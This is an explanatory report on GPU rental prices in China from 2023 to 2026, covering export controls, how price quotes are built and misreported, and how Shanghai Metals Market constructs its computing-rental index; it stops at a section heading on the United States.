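# GPU rental prices in China as a signal of compute scarcity or glut

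## What is rented when a Chinese firm rents GPUs?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that runs many calculations in parallel. AI developers use GPUs for training (building a model) and inference (running a finished model for its users). Few firms own as many GPUs as they want, and buying more is slow and expensive in China, where US export rules bar the best Nvidia chips, so many firms rent. In Chinese, this trade is called *suanli zulin* (算力租赁), "computing-power rental". Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting company, applies the term to any deal in which a buyer pays a recurring fee for time-limited access to GPU hardware, however long the contract runs (SMM, 2026). Elsewhere the same business is called "GPU cloud" or "GPU-as-a-service".

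GPU rents in China were very high in 2023 and early 2024, fell by about half during 2024 and climbed again in 2026. At each turn, commentators took the rents as evidence that smugglers were bringing in chips in bulk, that data centres stood empty, or that export controls had worked or had failed. To judge these claims, it helps to know what a renter gets for the price.

### Servers, instances and hours

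Chinese firms usually rent GPUs by the server, a machine that holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Chinese sellers call each GPU a "card". Training a large model can take hundreds or thousands of servers working together. The network between them then matters nearly as much as the chips, because a slow link leaves expensive cards idle. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a survey of the trade by a state research institute for telecoms and computing, treats fast direct links between machines as standard equipment in large AI clusters. A server inside a thousand-card cluster is therefore a better product than the same server on its own in a provincial machine room, although a price list may describe both identically.

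Sellers package the hardware in several ways. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets a whole server and installs and runs the software. In a cloud instance, the seller's software divides the machine, and the customer rents one or a few cards along with storage and support. Some companies rent out only rack space, power and cooling, and the customer brings the servers. CAICT excludes this business from its definition of computing services, though Chinese stock-market coverage often counts it as part of the rental trade. CAICT also describes a newer form, in which the seller charges per token (the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes) and the customer never learns which chip ran the model.

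Bare servers usually go by the month and instances by the "card-hour", one GPU for one hour. To compare them, a monthly server rent has to become an hourly one:

yuan per GPU-hour = monthly server rent ÷ (8 × 720)

Dividing the monthly rent of an eight-GPU server by 5,760 (eight GPUs times the 720 hours in a 30-day month) gives the price per GPU-hour. A server rented at 57,600 yuan a month therefore costs 10 yuan per GPU-hour. In a 31-day month, this method overstates the hourly price by about 3%, which is small compared with the differences between sellers' quotes.

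The formula does not account for idle time. A customer with a monthly contract pays for every hour, whether or not the cards are in use. If the cards in the example run for only half the month, each hour of use costs 20 yuan, and renting by the hour at 15 would have been cheaper. Hourly quotes tend to be higher than converted monthly ones for this reason, so the gap alone doesn't show that the market has moved.

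Contract length also matters, because a three-year rent for a chip is a different price from a one-month rent and adjusts to news only when the contract ends. *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*, a set of interviews by the Chinese business publication 豹变 (2026), reports that in the summer of 2026 high-end training cards generally required a commitment of one to three years, and that investors who financed whole fleets of servers signed tenants for three to five. 钛媒体's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了* found in December 2026 that small lessors let by the month or the quarter, partly because large customers do not offer them long leases and partly because the lessors fear fixing a price in such a fast-moving market.

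### Who rents to whom

The biggest sellers are the large cloud companies and the state telecom operators. CAICT names Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud, China Mobile's cloud arm, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud as the market leaders, without ranking them. The telecom operators also run platforms that offer other owners' spare machines alongside their own, so the company that bills the customer may not own the server.

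Specialist lessors make up a second, much more crowded tier. 东方财富网's *算力租赁“众生相* (2026), a Securities Times survey carried by a finance portal, counted more than 70 listed companies with some link to the trade, across 15 industries. A consultant interviewed for it described the business as hoarding cards and subletting them in parts. Some lessors own both the chips and the building, some own the chips and rent the room, and some supply only racks, cooling and electricity. Litong Electronics, one of the early movers, increased its computing revenue from 12 million yuan in 2023 to 1.2 billion in 2025. Range Intelligent came from the data-centre business, and Sharetronic entered by ordering servers worth 32.2 billion yuan. The list also includes companies whose main business is dyes, tourism or garden design. Some of the computing on offer has little to do with large AI models. Shunwang Technology,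 for example, rents out consumer graphics cards based in internet cafés and gaming hotels, mostly for rendering and games.

Local governments take part in the market through "smart computing centres" (*zhisuan zhongxin*), which are data centres for AI work, and through platforms that match the centres' spare capacity with users. CAICT describes several of these platforms. Shenzhen's links more than 130 pools of machines nationwide, and it matched a local start-up that needed to train a model with servers in the inland province of Guizhou. Hubei's sells cloud instances online and rents or sells whole servers and single chips offline. China Mobile's listing on the Sichuan platform had drawn just over ten customers by the time of the report, so a platform's existence is weak evidence of how much business it handles.

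钛媒体 describes brokers who own no cards and pass orders to larger data centres. It also describes small investors, called "cyber landlords" on social media, who buy a few dozen consumer cards and pay someone else to host them and rent them out. With several layers between owner and user, one idle server can appear in more than one broker's offers.

Internet companies are the main renters of high-end capacity, according to 中财网's *算力租赁量价齐升 估值重估窗口已开启* (2026), a brief summary of a stockbroker's note that gives no breakdown. The lessors who spoke to 豹变 also served university laboratories in chemistry, materials and medicine, one of which began with a 30,000-yuan trial and later spent 3 million. Game companies are popular with lessors because they have steady cash and care little about price. One lessor refused AI start-ups with only a few dozen staff, partly because banks lend against GPUs when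 the owner can show a long lease to a reliable tenant, and owners use those loans to buy more cards.

That habit of borrowing makes Chinese lessors unusually dependent on rent. An industry researcher told 豹变 that many foreign companies rent out spare capacity after their own operations have covered much of the hardware's cost, whereas most Chinese lessors must pay for chips and buildings out of the rent. If that is right, a fall in rents should hurt Chinese lessors sooner than those foreign companies.

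The size of the market is uncertain. CAICT estimated that AI computing services in China were worth more than 130 billion yuan in 2025, but 50 billion of that came from consumer products such as cloud desktops. 豹变 cites a later CAICT figure of 68 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026 alone, up 62% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies 42 billion for the first quarter of 2025, or 168 billion for the full year even without further growth. The two estimates probably define the market differently, and neither isolates rented Nvidia servers.

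### The chips and the export rules

The US restricted chip sales to China in three steps. In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to sell certain chips to China, and on 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a general rule on advanced chips and supercomputers, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), an alert from the law firm WSGR. These restrictions covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China slower versions, the A800 and H800, until the Bureau's rule of 17 October 2023 extended the controls to less capable chips and more countries, as a legal briefing on Mondaq explains. The 2023 rule covered the A800, the H800 and even the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

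The rule that took effect in November 2023 also changed how lessors got their stock. Before then, some had Nvidia partner certificates that let them buy directly, at 30 to 50% less than uncertified competitors paid. Afterwards, according to 证券时报's *算力租赁市场*, the certificates covered only unrestricted products such as network switches.

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which it designed to stay within the limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence as well. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). The government reversed its position about three months later (Becher, 2025).

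The stronger H200 formally became available under licence in 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US commerce official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US allowance may be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland. NVIDIA's August outlook still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China (NVIDIA, 2026).

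| Chip | On sale from | Type | Export status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | Data-centre GPU | US licence required since 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | Successor to the A100 | US licence required since 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | H100 with more and faster memory | US licences since early 2026; Chinese import approval also needed |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | Reduced chip for the Chinese market | US licence required since April 2025; some granted from August 2025 |
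| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | Data-centre GPU of the newer Blackwell generation | US licence required; far above the 2023 limits |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 2022 | Consumer graphics card | US licence required since the October 2023 rule |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2023 | Chinese AI chip | Domestic sale, so no US export licence |

A Chinese firm can also rent chips that never enter China. One of 豹变's interviewees runs a company from Melbourne and had put $11 million into computing capacity in Kuala Lumpur alone. A Chinese lessor's price quote is evidence about chips inside China only if it states where the server is.

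### Scarcity, glut and the use of a price

GPU time is scarce when users want more at the usual price than owners can supply, so rents rise. There is a glut when owners have more to sell than users want at a price that covers the owners' costs. Because these conditions refer to different prices, a market can easily have neither. It can also have a scarcity of one good and a glut of another, as when users queue for large H100 clusters while scattered older machines go unrented.

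Occupancy and utilisation get confused with these measures and with each other. Occupancy is the share of installed GPUs that someone has rented or that the owner has assigned to a user. Utilisation is how heavily those occupied GPUs are used. If a laboratory leases a server for a year but runs it only one day in three, the server's GPUs are fully occupied, but their utilisation is at most a third.

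An owner's profit depends on how much of the time the server is rented. Suppose the server in the earlier example, which rents for 57,600 yuan a month, cost 2 million yuan to buy. If always rented, it would bring in 691,200 yuan a year, or about 2.76 million over four years, the payback period that one of the lessors in 豹变's report uses to set his prices. The owner would therefore need a tenant about 72% of the time to recover the purchase price over that period, before paying for electricity, space or interest. Even a fully rented machine room can lose money. The operator of a small one in Ningxia told 钛媒体 that he took in about 100,000 yuan a month when every card was rented, against costs of 110,000.

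Occupancy, utilisation and the number of chips would be better evidence of scarcity than prices, but owners mostly do not publish them. Listed lessors disclose purchases and revenue in yuan, data-centre companies count racks, and local platforms report total computing speed in petaflops, with all kinds of chip combined. Shenzhen's platform claims more than 17,000 petaflops, which could mean about 17,000 H100s or about 54,000 A100s at the 16-bit precision common in AI training.

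Announced orders are an even less reliable guide to supply, because the servers may never arrive. Lianhua, a maker of food seasoning, ordered 330 GPU servers and had received only a handful when it reported on the purchase in November 2024, according to 东方财富网. The landscape designer L&A Design planned to buy 128 and stopped after eight. On 1 December 2026, the aerospace-parts maker Maixinlin cancelled an 890-million-yuan contract for 128 servers, none of which had arrived. Owners whose cards were imported in violation of US rules also have a reason not to disclose how many they have.

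A rental price is harder to hide, because a seller has to quote one to find a customer. It can also change within weeks, long before an annual report appears. These are the main reasons it is useful as a signal. But it reflects only the rentable stock, meaning the chips that owners offer to outside customers. The H200s that ByteDance or Tencent keep for their own models have no rental price, and they affect the market price only indirectly, by letting those companies rent less from others.

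## What were H100 and A100 rents in China from 2023 to 2025?

In China, a server with eight H100s rented for 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month in early 2024 and for about 75,000 that October. The hourly price per GPU fell from 21–31 yuan ($2.92–$4.38) to 13 yuan ($1.82). Much of the later commentary relies on these prices, which come from a single news article that got its unit wrong. The evidence on A100 rents is thinner. Most of the prices that survive from 2023 are purchase prices, and there are hardly any rental prices from 2025.

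The dollar figures here use a rate of 7.14 yuan to the dollar, as in the article's English version. The yuan traded between about 6.7 and 7.3 to the dollar during 2023, so dollar prices for that year could be off by a few per cent.

### The H100 price and its unit

The article appeared on 21 October 2024 on 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* is an English adaptation of it. The Chinese version gives the H100 rents for a "single card". KrASIA hardened this to "per card per month", in a sentence that also explains that H100s usually rent in groups of eight. The hourly price depends heavily on which unit is right:

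if per card: 75,000 ÷ 720 = 104 yuan, or $14.59, per GPU-hour

if per server: 75,000 ÷ (8 × 720) = 13 yuan, or $1.82, per GPU-hour

World prices suggest that the quoted rent was for a whole server, not a single card. That same month, Cheah, in *$2 H100s* (2024), counted seven resale markets that offered H100s for under $2 an hour, down from about $8 in 2023. A Chinese firm that could rent an H100 abroad for $2 had little reason to pay $14.59 for one at home. The per-card reading seems even less plausible for early 2024, when it would put the rent at $23 to $35 an hour.

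Another figure in the article shows that the monthly rent of 75,000 yuan cannot be per card. A source told 36Kr that a computing centre built on H100s can take more than five years to break even. At 75,000 yuan per card, a fully rented eight-GPU server would bring in 600,000 yuan a month, or 36 million over five years, which is far more than any such server cost. TrendForce cites a purchase price of 2.45 million yuan for a system with the newer H200 in February 2025, which an owner would have recovered in about four months at that rate. At 75,000 yuan per server, recovering 2.45 million would take 33 months with no idle time or running costs, so five years is believable after adding electricity, interest and empty months.

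36Kr's prices for the RTX 4090 seem to have the same fault. The article put the monthly rent at about 13,000 yuan per card at the start of 2024 and 7,000 to 8,000 in October. But it gave the card's peak purchase price as 18,000 to 19,000 yuan, which an owner charging 13,000 a month would have recovered in about six weeks. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* reports a July 2026 deal in which an eight-card 4090 server rented for 7,000 yuan a month, when sellers were asking 6,800 to 8,800. These 2026 prices can't confirm a 2024 quote exactly, but they are close to 36Kr's October price for a single card and far below the 56,000 yuan that eight cards would bring in at 7,000 each. 36Kr most likely collected market quotes for servers and labelled them as quotes for cards.

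The percentage fall survives this mistake, because the same unit applies at both dates. It is much more sensitive to the starting figure:

from 120,000 yuan: (120,000 − 75,000) ÷ 120,000 = 38%

from 180,000 yuan: (180,000 − 75,000) ÷ 180,000 = 58%

KrASIA's "about 50%" is the fall from 150,000 yuan, the midpoint of the winter range of 120,000 to 180,000 yuan, to the October price of 75,000 yuan. A range that wide presumably covers different products, perhaps isolated machines at the bottom and well-connected clusters or short contracts at the top. If the October price was for a basic server, the right comparison is with 120,000 yuan, and the fall was nearer 38%. If it was for the kind of server that cost 180,000 yuan in the winter, the fall was 58%. 36Kr did not describe the offers closely enough to show which comparison is right, so "about half" is a fair summary, give or take about ten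 points. The same method gives a fall of 38 to 46% for the 4090, so "about 50%" slightly overstates the fall for that card.

### How an October price became a March price

Five months later, on 26 March 2025, MIT Technology Review (2025) repeated the figures in a report on unused Chinese data centres. It gave 75,000 yuan a month as the current rent for an H100 server, down from 180,000, and credited the Chinese outlet Zhineng Yongxian.

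Zhineng Yongxian (智能涌现, "Intelligent Emergence") belongs to 36Kr. *The Eastern Answer to AI Development* (2025), a 36Kr post about one of the company's conferences, names "Intelligent Emergence" as 36Kr's own text-and-image account. Both prices also match the October article, so the "current" rent of March 2025 was almost certainly 156 days old. The channel could have checked the market again in early 2025 and found the same price, but then rents that had halved in ten months would have had to stay flat for the next five.

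MIT Technology Review corrected the unit by giving the price for a server, but it left out the lower starting figure of 120,000 yuan. As a result, its figures showed a fall of 58% rather than one between 38 and 58%.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and many Chinese firms wanted to run it. To learn about the market after that release, we need a rent from a later date, such as March 2025, rather than one from October 2024.

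Several sites give 75,000 yuan as the Chinese H100 rent, but they all trace back to the MIT Technology Review report, so they don't independently confirm the figure. eMarketer's summary of the report also used the present tense for what H100 servers "now rent" for. TechSpot's retelling included a black-market price of up to 200,000 yuan for one H100 at the height of demand, which is easy to confuse with the 180,000 yuan charged to rent eight of them for a month.

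### A100 rents and the peak of 2023

Reports on 2023 describe a very tight market, but most give purchase prices for chips, not rents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* put the A800, a slower version of the A100 made for China, at about 90,000 yuan that summer and nearly 110,000 two weeks later. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) gives a price of almost 100,000 yuan for the A100. A buyer may pay more for a chip because rents have risen or because the chip may soon be impossible to get, so these prices are not a reliable guide to rents.

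The clearest sign that rents themselves rose is a price increase by Winner Technology, a Shanghai company that supplies shops with data on their visitors and had recently gone into computing. On 14 November 2023, four weeks after Washington extended its chip controls, Winner doubled its charge for A100 servers with immediate effect, as Wu and Liao report in *China's Winner Tech Hits Limit Up Two Days in a Row* (2023). They give neither the old price nor the new one. An employee said Winner's supplier, Sichuan Bingji Technology, had raised its own charge. Winner's shares closed up 20% that day and 12% the next, and the Shenzhen stock exchange questioned the company about having first announced the increase on WeChat.

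Bingji's accounts give a rough idea of the level before the increase. Winner Technology's filing of September 2023 reports that Bingji took in 92.83 million yuan from January to July 2023, unaudited, and ran more than 320 servers of its own:

92.83 million ÷ (7 months × 320 servers) ≈ 41,400 yuan per server per month

That comes to 7.2 yuan, or about $1, per GPU-hour. The machines were probably A100 servers. The filing lists Bingji's computing power as 1,600 petaflops, or 5 petaflops per server if that total refers to the 320 servers. Eight A100s reach 5 petaflops at Nvidia's highest 16-bit rating, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations.

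The true rent could be higher or lower than this estimate. Bingji's revenue was running at four times the 2022 rate, so it probably had fewer than 320 servers in the early months and earned more from each. Some servers may also have stood unrented for part of the time, which would make the true rent higher than the average. But the data centre held nearly 500 servers in all, and if the revenue includes income from the other 180 or so, the average drops to about 26,500 yuan.

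If Winner doubled its charge from about 41,400 yuan, an A100 server cost about 83,000 yuan a month in November 2023, or $2 per GPU-hour. This is the closest thing to a yuan figure for the 2023 peak, but it is weak because it relies on Bingji's average revenue, which may not have matched Winner's price.

The only market price for 2024 comes from a Financial Times survey that found eight A100s on offer in China for about $6 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. That is 75 cents per GPU-hour, or roughly 31,000 yuan a month for the server, which is well below the guess for November 2023 and a little below the estimate for early 2023. Some of the gap may come from comparing one company's revenue with a survey of offers.

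Official list prices are much higher. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, lists one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory at 21.3 yuan an hour on demand or 10,229 yuan a month. The monthly price works out at 14.2 yuan an hour, more than two and a half times what the Financial Times found. It equals 480 hours at the on-demand rate, so monthly rental is cheaper for a customer who needs the card for more than two-thirds of the month. The list is undated, so it helps in comparing on-demand and monthly prices but is almost no use for tracking the market.

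Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024) lists a server with eight H800s at HK$320,000 a month. Cyberport is the technology park that runs Hong Kong's AI subsidy scheme. At 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, the price is $7.12 per GPU-hour, or about 293,000 yuan a month for the server. That is 63% above the top of 36Kr's range for early 2024, even though the H800 is the less capable chip. It is much closer to Cheah's $8 for 2023, and Cyberport may have set it when those prices still held. Customers presumably paid less than this list price, because the scheme exists to subsidise them.

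### The dated record and its gaps

The table below leaves out purchase prices.

| Date | Hardware | Rent as reported or estimated | Yuan per GPU-hour | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2023 | A100 (probably) | About 41,400 yuan per server per month, estimated from revenue | 7.2 | 1.01 | Winner Technology |
| November 2023 | A100 | Charge doubled, no level given | – | – | Wu and Liao |
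| 2023 | H100 | No yuan quote | – | – | – |
| Early 2024 | H100 | 120,000–180,000 yuan per server per month | 20.8–31.3 | 2.92–4.38 | KrASIA |
| 2024 | H800, Hong Kong | HK$320,000 per server per month, list price | 50.9 | 7.12 | Cyberport |
| 2024 | A100 | $6 per server per hour | 5.4 | 0.75 | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2024 | H100 | 75,000 yuan per server per month | 13.0 | 1.82 | KrASIA |
| March 2025 | H100 | 75,000 yuan again, almost certainly the October 2024 figure | – | – | MIT Technology Review |
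| 2025 | A100, H20 | No yuan quote | – | – | – |
| Undated | A100, 40 GB | 10,229 yuan per GPU per month, list price | 14.2 | 1.99 | CTyun |

Without an H100 rent for China in 2023, we can't tell how far rents had already fallen by early 2024, when 36Kr's figures begin. At Cheah's world price of $8 an hour, a server would have cost about 329,000 yuan a month, nearly twice the top of 36Kr's range for early 2024. If Chinese rents were close to that, most of the fall to 75,000 yuan happened before 36Kr's figures begin. But China had its own supply problems in 2023, and its rents may not have followed those elsewhere.

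The evidence for 2025 consists of commentary and some company accounts. In the Wallstreetcn article of 23 January, Wang Wei, chief technology officer of the cloud software company ZStack, said that A100 dealers had made money in 2023 but that the market was much cooler in 2024, with many cards still unopened. Another executive in the article calculated that a computing centre with 60% of its equipment rented would need more than seven years to break even. That suggests low rents, but calculating them from the payback time would require knowing what the centre cost to build and run.

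Lessors' profit margins are no better as a substitute for rent data. Hongjing Technology's auditors, answering questions from the Shenzhen exchange in December 2025, restated the gross margin on its computing business as 19.6% in 2023, 12.6% in 2024 and 11.8% in the first half of 2025. Rents that fell and then levelled off could explain this, but so could a change in the mix of business, because the margin combines rent from Hongjing's own servers with subletting and fees for assembling equipment. Its computing revenue grew from about 116 million yuan in 2023 to nearly 1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 alone. 利通电子's *关于上海证券交易所对公司2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025), a reply to the Shanghai exchange from Litong Electronics, the early entrant to the trade, shows that its computing revenue and margin both rose sharply in 2024, the year in which quoted rents halved. Leases signed before the fall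 could account for that.

The most frustrating gap in the record is the lack of dated H20 rents in yuan for the few months after DeepSeek released R1. Chinese firms could still buy the H20 without a US licence when R1 came out, and those rents would show whether the rush to run the model made GPU time scarcer.

It is also unclear when H100 rents stopped falling. In October 2024, a chip analyst told 36Kr that they might drop further once Nvidia's next generation arrived and were unlikely to steady within six months, so 75,000 yuan may not have been the lowest price. SMM's daily A100 rents might have helped, but they date from July 2026. Rents could have reached their lowest point at almost any time between October 2024 and the increases of 2026, so a straight line joining the two on a chart would not reflect recorded prices in between.

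## How far can a quoted rent be trusted?

Reports of Chinese rents in 2024 give almost no details of the deals. 36Kr did not say whether its figure of 75,000 yuan was an asking price or the price a customer paid, how long the lease ran, or whether the price included electricity and tax. Reports from 2026 often give these details, and they show that two accurate quotes for the same chip can easily differ by a quarter or more.

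### Asking, bidding and paying

In early July 2026, lessors in China were asking 75,000 to 80,000 yuan a month for a server with eight H100s, according to SMM. A regional telecom operator was bidding 65,000 to 68,000. The asking price was 10 to 23% above the bid, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Lessors mostly refused to deal with operators, so neither range can be taken as what anyone paid. The rent a reporter was quoted would have depended on whether they asked a lessor or the operator.

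Deals can close well below the typical asking price. The RTX 4090 server that rented for 7,000 yuan that month went for close to the lowest asking price, which the lessor explained by saying, "No choice." Small rental platforms were offering only 6,000 to 6,300 yuan.

Public price lists can be even less accurate. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) gives three monthly rents for servers with eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips. Two operators quoted 13,500 and about 15,000 yuan, while online lists showed about 22,000, or 63% more than the lowest quote. The chips may not have been the same version, and SMM expected discounts on annual leases to narrow the gap. Few customers rented the servers even at 13,500 yuan, so the lowest quote may have been above the price needed to rent them all out.

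Low quotes can mislead as well. SMM's *4090 Market Differentiation Evident* (2026) describes a data centre that has let 30 of its 32 servers and offers the last two cheaply. Two servers are no use to a customer who needs a cluster, and SMM warns that their price does not represent the market. Even a real transaction price can be out of date. The same report mentions a platform with a long contract for 4090 servers at 5,800 yuan a month, signed in October 2025. By July 2026 the market price was around 7,000.

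The widest gap is between two rental prices for the same chip, the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. SMM's July report lists an eight-card server at 8,500 yuan a month. CTyun's list price of 10,229 yuan per card comes to about 81,800 yuan for eight, nearly ten times as much. However, CTyun sells a cloud service rather than a bare machine, and its undated list may be years older.

### What the price includes

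Contract length probably matters most. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tracks world H100 rents by contract length. The figures below, in dollars per GPU-hour, come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices it collected. "On demand" means the customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time.

| Period | On demand | One-year contract |
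|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |

In the second quarter of 2024, an hour on demand cost 66% more than an hour under a typical one-year contract, so comparing an on-demand price with a later contract price overstates a fall in rents. Someone who compared an on-demand price of $3.90 that spring with a one-year price of $2.00 in the autumn would conclude that rents had dropped by 49%, although on-demand rents fell by about 23% and one-year rents by about 15%. One-year rents fell by only a third between the second half of 2023 and the end of 2024, a milder drop than the crash from about $8 to under $2 that Cheah described.

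The size of a rent increase also depends on the length of the contract. From May to November 2026, rents for Nvidia's newer B200 rose by 28% on the spot market, where customers rent for immediate use, by 22% on 12-month contracts and by 14% on 24-month contracts. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports these figures from the data company Silicon Data.

GPUs may not be available at the quoted on-demand price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026 because existing customers would not give theirs up.

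Prepayment has a smaller effect. SemiAnalysis's one-year prices assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. On a one-year lease at 75,000 yuan a month, the prepayment is 225,000 yuan. If it covers the last three months, the customer pays that rent about ten months early on average. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, the interest on the early payment is about 11,250 yuan, or 1.25% of the year's rent. A lessor may value the security more than the interest, since a customer who has prepaid is less likely to abandon the lease.

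Networking can cost extra. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) reports that in August 2026 one data centre in southern China was asking 11,500 yuan a month for a server with RTX 5090s, Nvidia's newer consumer card. Connecting it to nearby servers by a fast network cost another 1,000 yuan a month, or 9% more.

Electricity's share of the rent depends on the card. Eight H100s running at their full 700 watts each use about 4,000 kilowatt-hours in a 720-hour month. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 2,000 yuan, less than 3% of a monthly rent of 75,000 yuan. Eight RTX 4090s at 450 watts each use about 1,300 yuan of electricity, nearly a fifth of a monthly rent of 7,000 yuan.

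SMM's H100 rents include 13% value-added tax. A rent of 75,000 yuan with tax is about 66,400 yuan without it, which is in the middle of the telecom operator's bids. SMM doesn't indicate that those bids excluded tax, but comparing a rent that includes tax with one that doesn't could by itself produce a difference that large.

Regional differences are harder to interpret. On the day the southern data centre was asking 11,500 yuan for its 5090 servers, the highest quote in western China was 16,000, or 39% more, even though electricity tends to be cheap there. The southern centre offered single servers for at least six months, but SMM did not give the terms of the western offer, so location may not explain the difference. Order size can also raise or lower the price. SMM thinks short leases and split batches may cost more per server, but the last two machines in a data centre may rent cheaply.

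### Customers who may not exist

In July 2026, two requests to lease H100 servers reached the market, one from a customer in Hangzhou and the other from a customer negotiating with a supplier in Inner Mongolia. Each was for 128 servers, for a total of 2,048 GPUs. One service provider told SMM that no single supplier could deliver a cluster of even 128 servers. Others in the trade pointed out that running the full version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a common reason to rent H100s, takes far fewer than 128 servers. SMM concluded that reported demand differed significantly from real demand.

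The two requests may have come from the same customer through different brokers, though SMM did not suggest this. The supply was also unclear. In one report that day, SMM put the Inner Mongolian supplier's stock at 64 servers. In another, it described 32 servers in Inner Mongolia and 64 more due to start up in Xinjiang in August. Either SMM was writing about two suppliers or somebody mixed up the numbers.

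Brokers are even more prominent in the black market for servers with Nvidia's B300. That market sets purchase prices, not rents, but it illustrates how little participants can know about what is for sale. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026) follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 of the servers were for sale there. At a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen. Three of an owner's employees arrived more than two hours later. After two months, the broker had not made a deal. Another broker explained that owners cannot tell real customers from competitors and onlookers, and fear being reported, so they deal with buyers through intermediaries. This makes it harder for anyone to check an offer.

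When many people pass on the same request, a small amount of real demand can look much larger, even if nobody lies about the price.

### How SMM builds its indices

SMM began publishing daily rents in July 2026 and a composite index on 21 September. Its chief computing analyst, Liu Xiaolei, said in November that the market suffered from inconsistent hardware, scattered deals and opaque transaction prices, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). SMM builds the index in five steps:

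1. It collects completed deals, offers from suppliers, reports from intermediaries and public price lists.
2. It adjusts the prices to standard terms. For the H100, SMM (2026) specifies a whole server with eight 80-gigabyte cards, which the customer rents for at least a month, receives within two weeks and pays for in cash. The price includes tax, the electricity the GPUs use, storage inside the machine and an internet connection of up to 1 gigabit per second. It leaves out hosting, maintenance and software services.
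3. It cleans the data, giving some prices more weight than others, and works out where prices fall in the ranking from cheapest to dearest.
4. It publishes a low price, a high price and a volume-weighted average for each combination of card, region and lease term. One such combination is SMM (2026)'s monthly rent for an 80-gigabyte A100 server in the Yangtze River Delta.
5. It converts all the cards into "standard computing units", each equal to one H100, and combines their rents into a single price per card-hour, which stood at 16.535 yuan on 20 November.

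The volume-weighted average in the fourth step deals with the problem of leftover servers. If 30 servers rent for 75,000 yuan and two go for 60,000, the simple average of the two prices is 67,500. Weighting by the number of servers gives:

(30 × 75,000 + 2 × 60,000) ÷ 32 ≈ 74,100 yuan

Standard terms also prevent mistakes about tax, lease length and units, such as the one that turned 36Kr's server rents into card rents, but they do not cover the network between servers. SMM's separate "retail" prices are less uniform because they are advertised prices, and each seller sets its own terms for electricity, bandwidth and storage. SMM states that they are not transaction prices.

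### What an index cannot repair

SMM's composite does not cover customised capacity or private deals. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, so the biggest deals are probably the most likely to be missing. Even when a contract is public, the rent may not be clear. In mid-2026 a subsidiary of Xingyun Technology signed a five-year leasing deal worth 5.5 billion yuan, or about 92 million yuan a month, but SMM did not report the number of servers, so the rent per server cannot be calculated.

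Another problem with converting cards into H100s is that a customer often can't replace one card with another. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, points out that GPUs differ in their software, their links to other machines and the work they suit. Location can also be an obstacle. Some potential customers for Huawei's 910B2 needed the servers in their own data centres, to run alongside their existing machines. The operator could not easily move the servers, but a conversion rate would still count them as a certain number of H100s.

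SMM's announcement of the index does not give its conversion rates, and the choice matters a great deal. The 40-gigabyte A100 server at 8,500 yuan a month costs 1.48 yuan per GPU-hour. By Nvidia's specifications, this A100 has about 32% of the H100's 16-bit computing speed and 46% of its memory speed. Training depends heavily on the first, while generating text with a finished model often depends more on the second. The same rent therefore gives two prices per H100 equivalent:

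by computing speed: 1.48 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 4.7 yuan

by memory speed: 1.48 ÷ 0.464 ≈ 3.2 yuan

The first result is 47% higher than the second, and neither is wrong. The composite also depends on how much weight each card gets. In a market with two cards, one renting for 15 yuan per H100 equivalent and the other for 5, the index is 10 if each has half the weight. If the more expensive card's weight rises to 70%, the index rises 20% to 12, although neither rent has changed. A rise in SMM's composite is therefore more convincing when the rents of individual cards also rise.

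### The same problem in the United States

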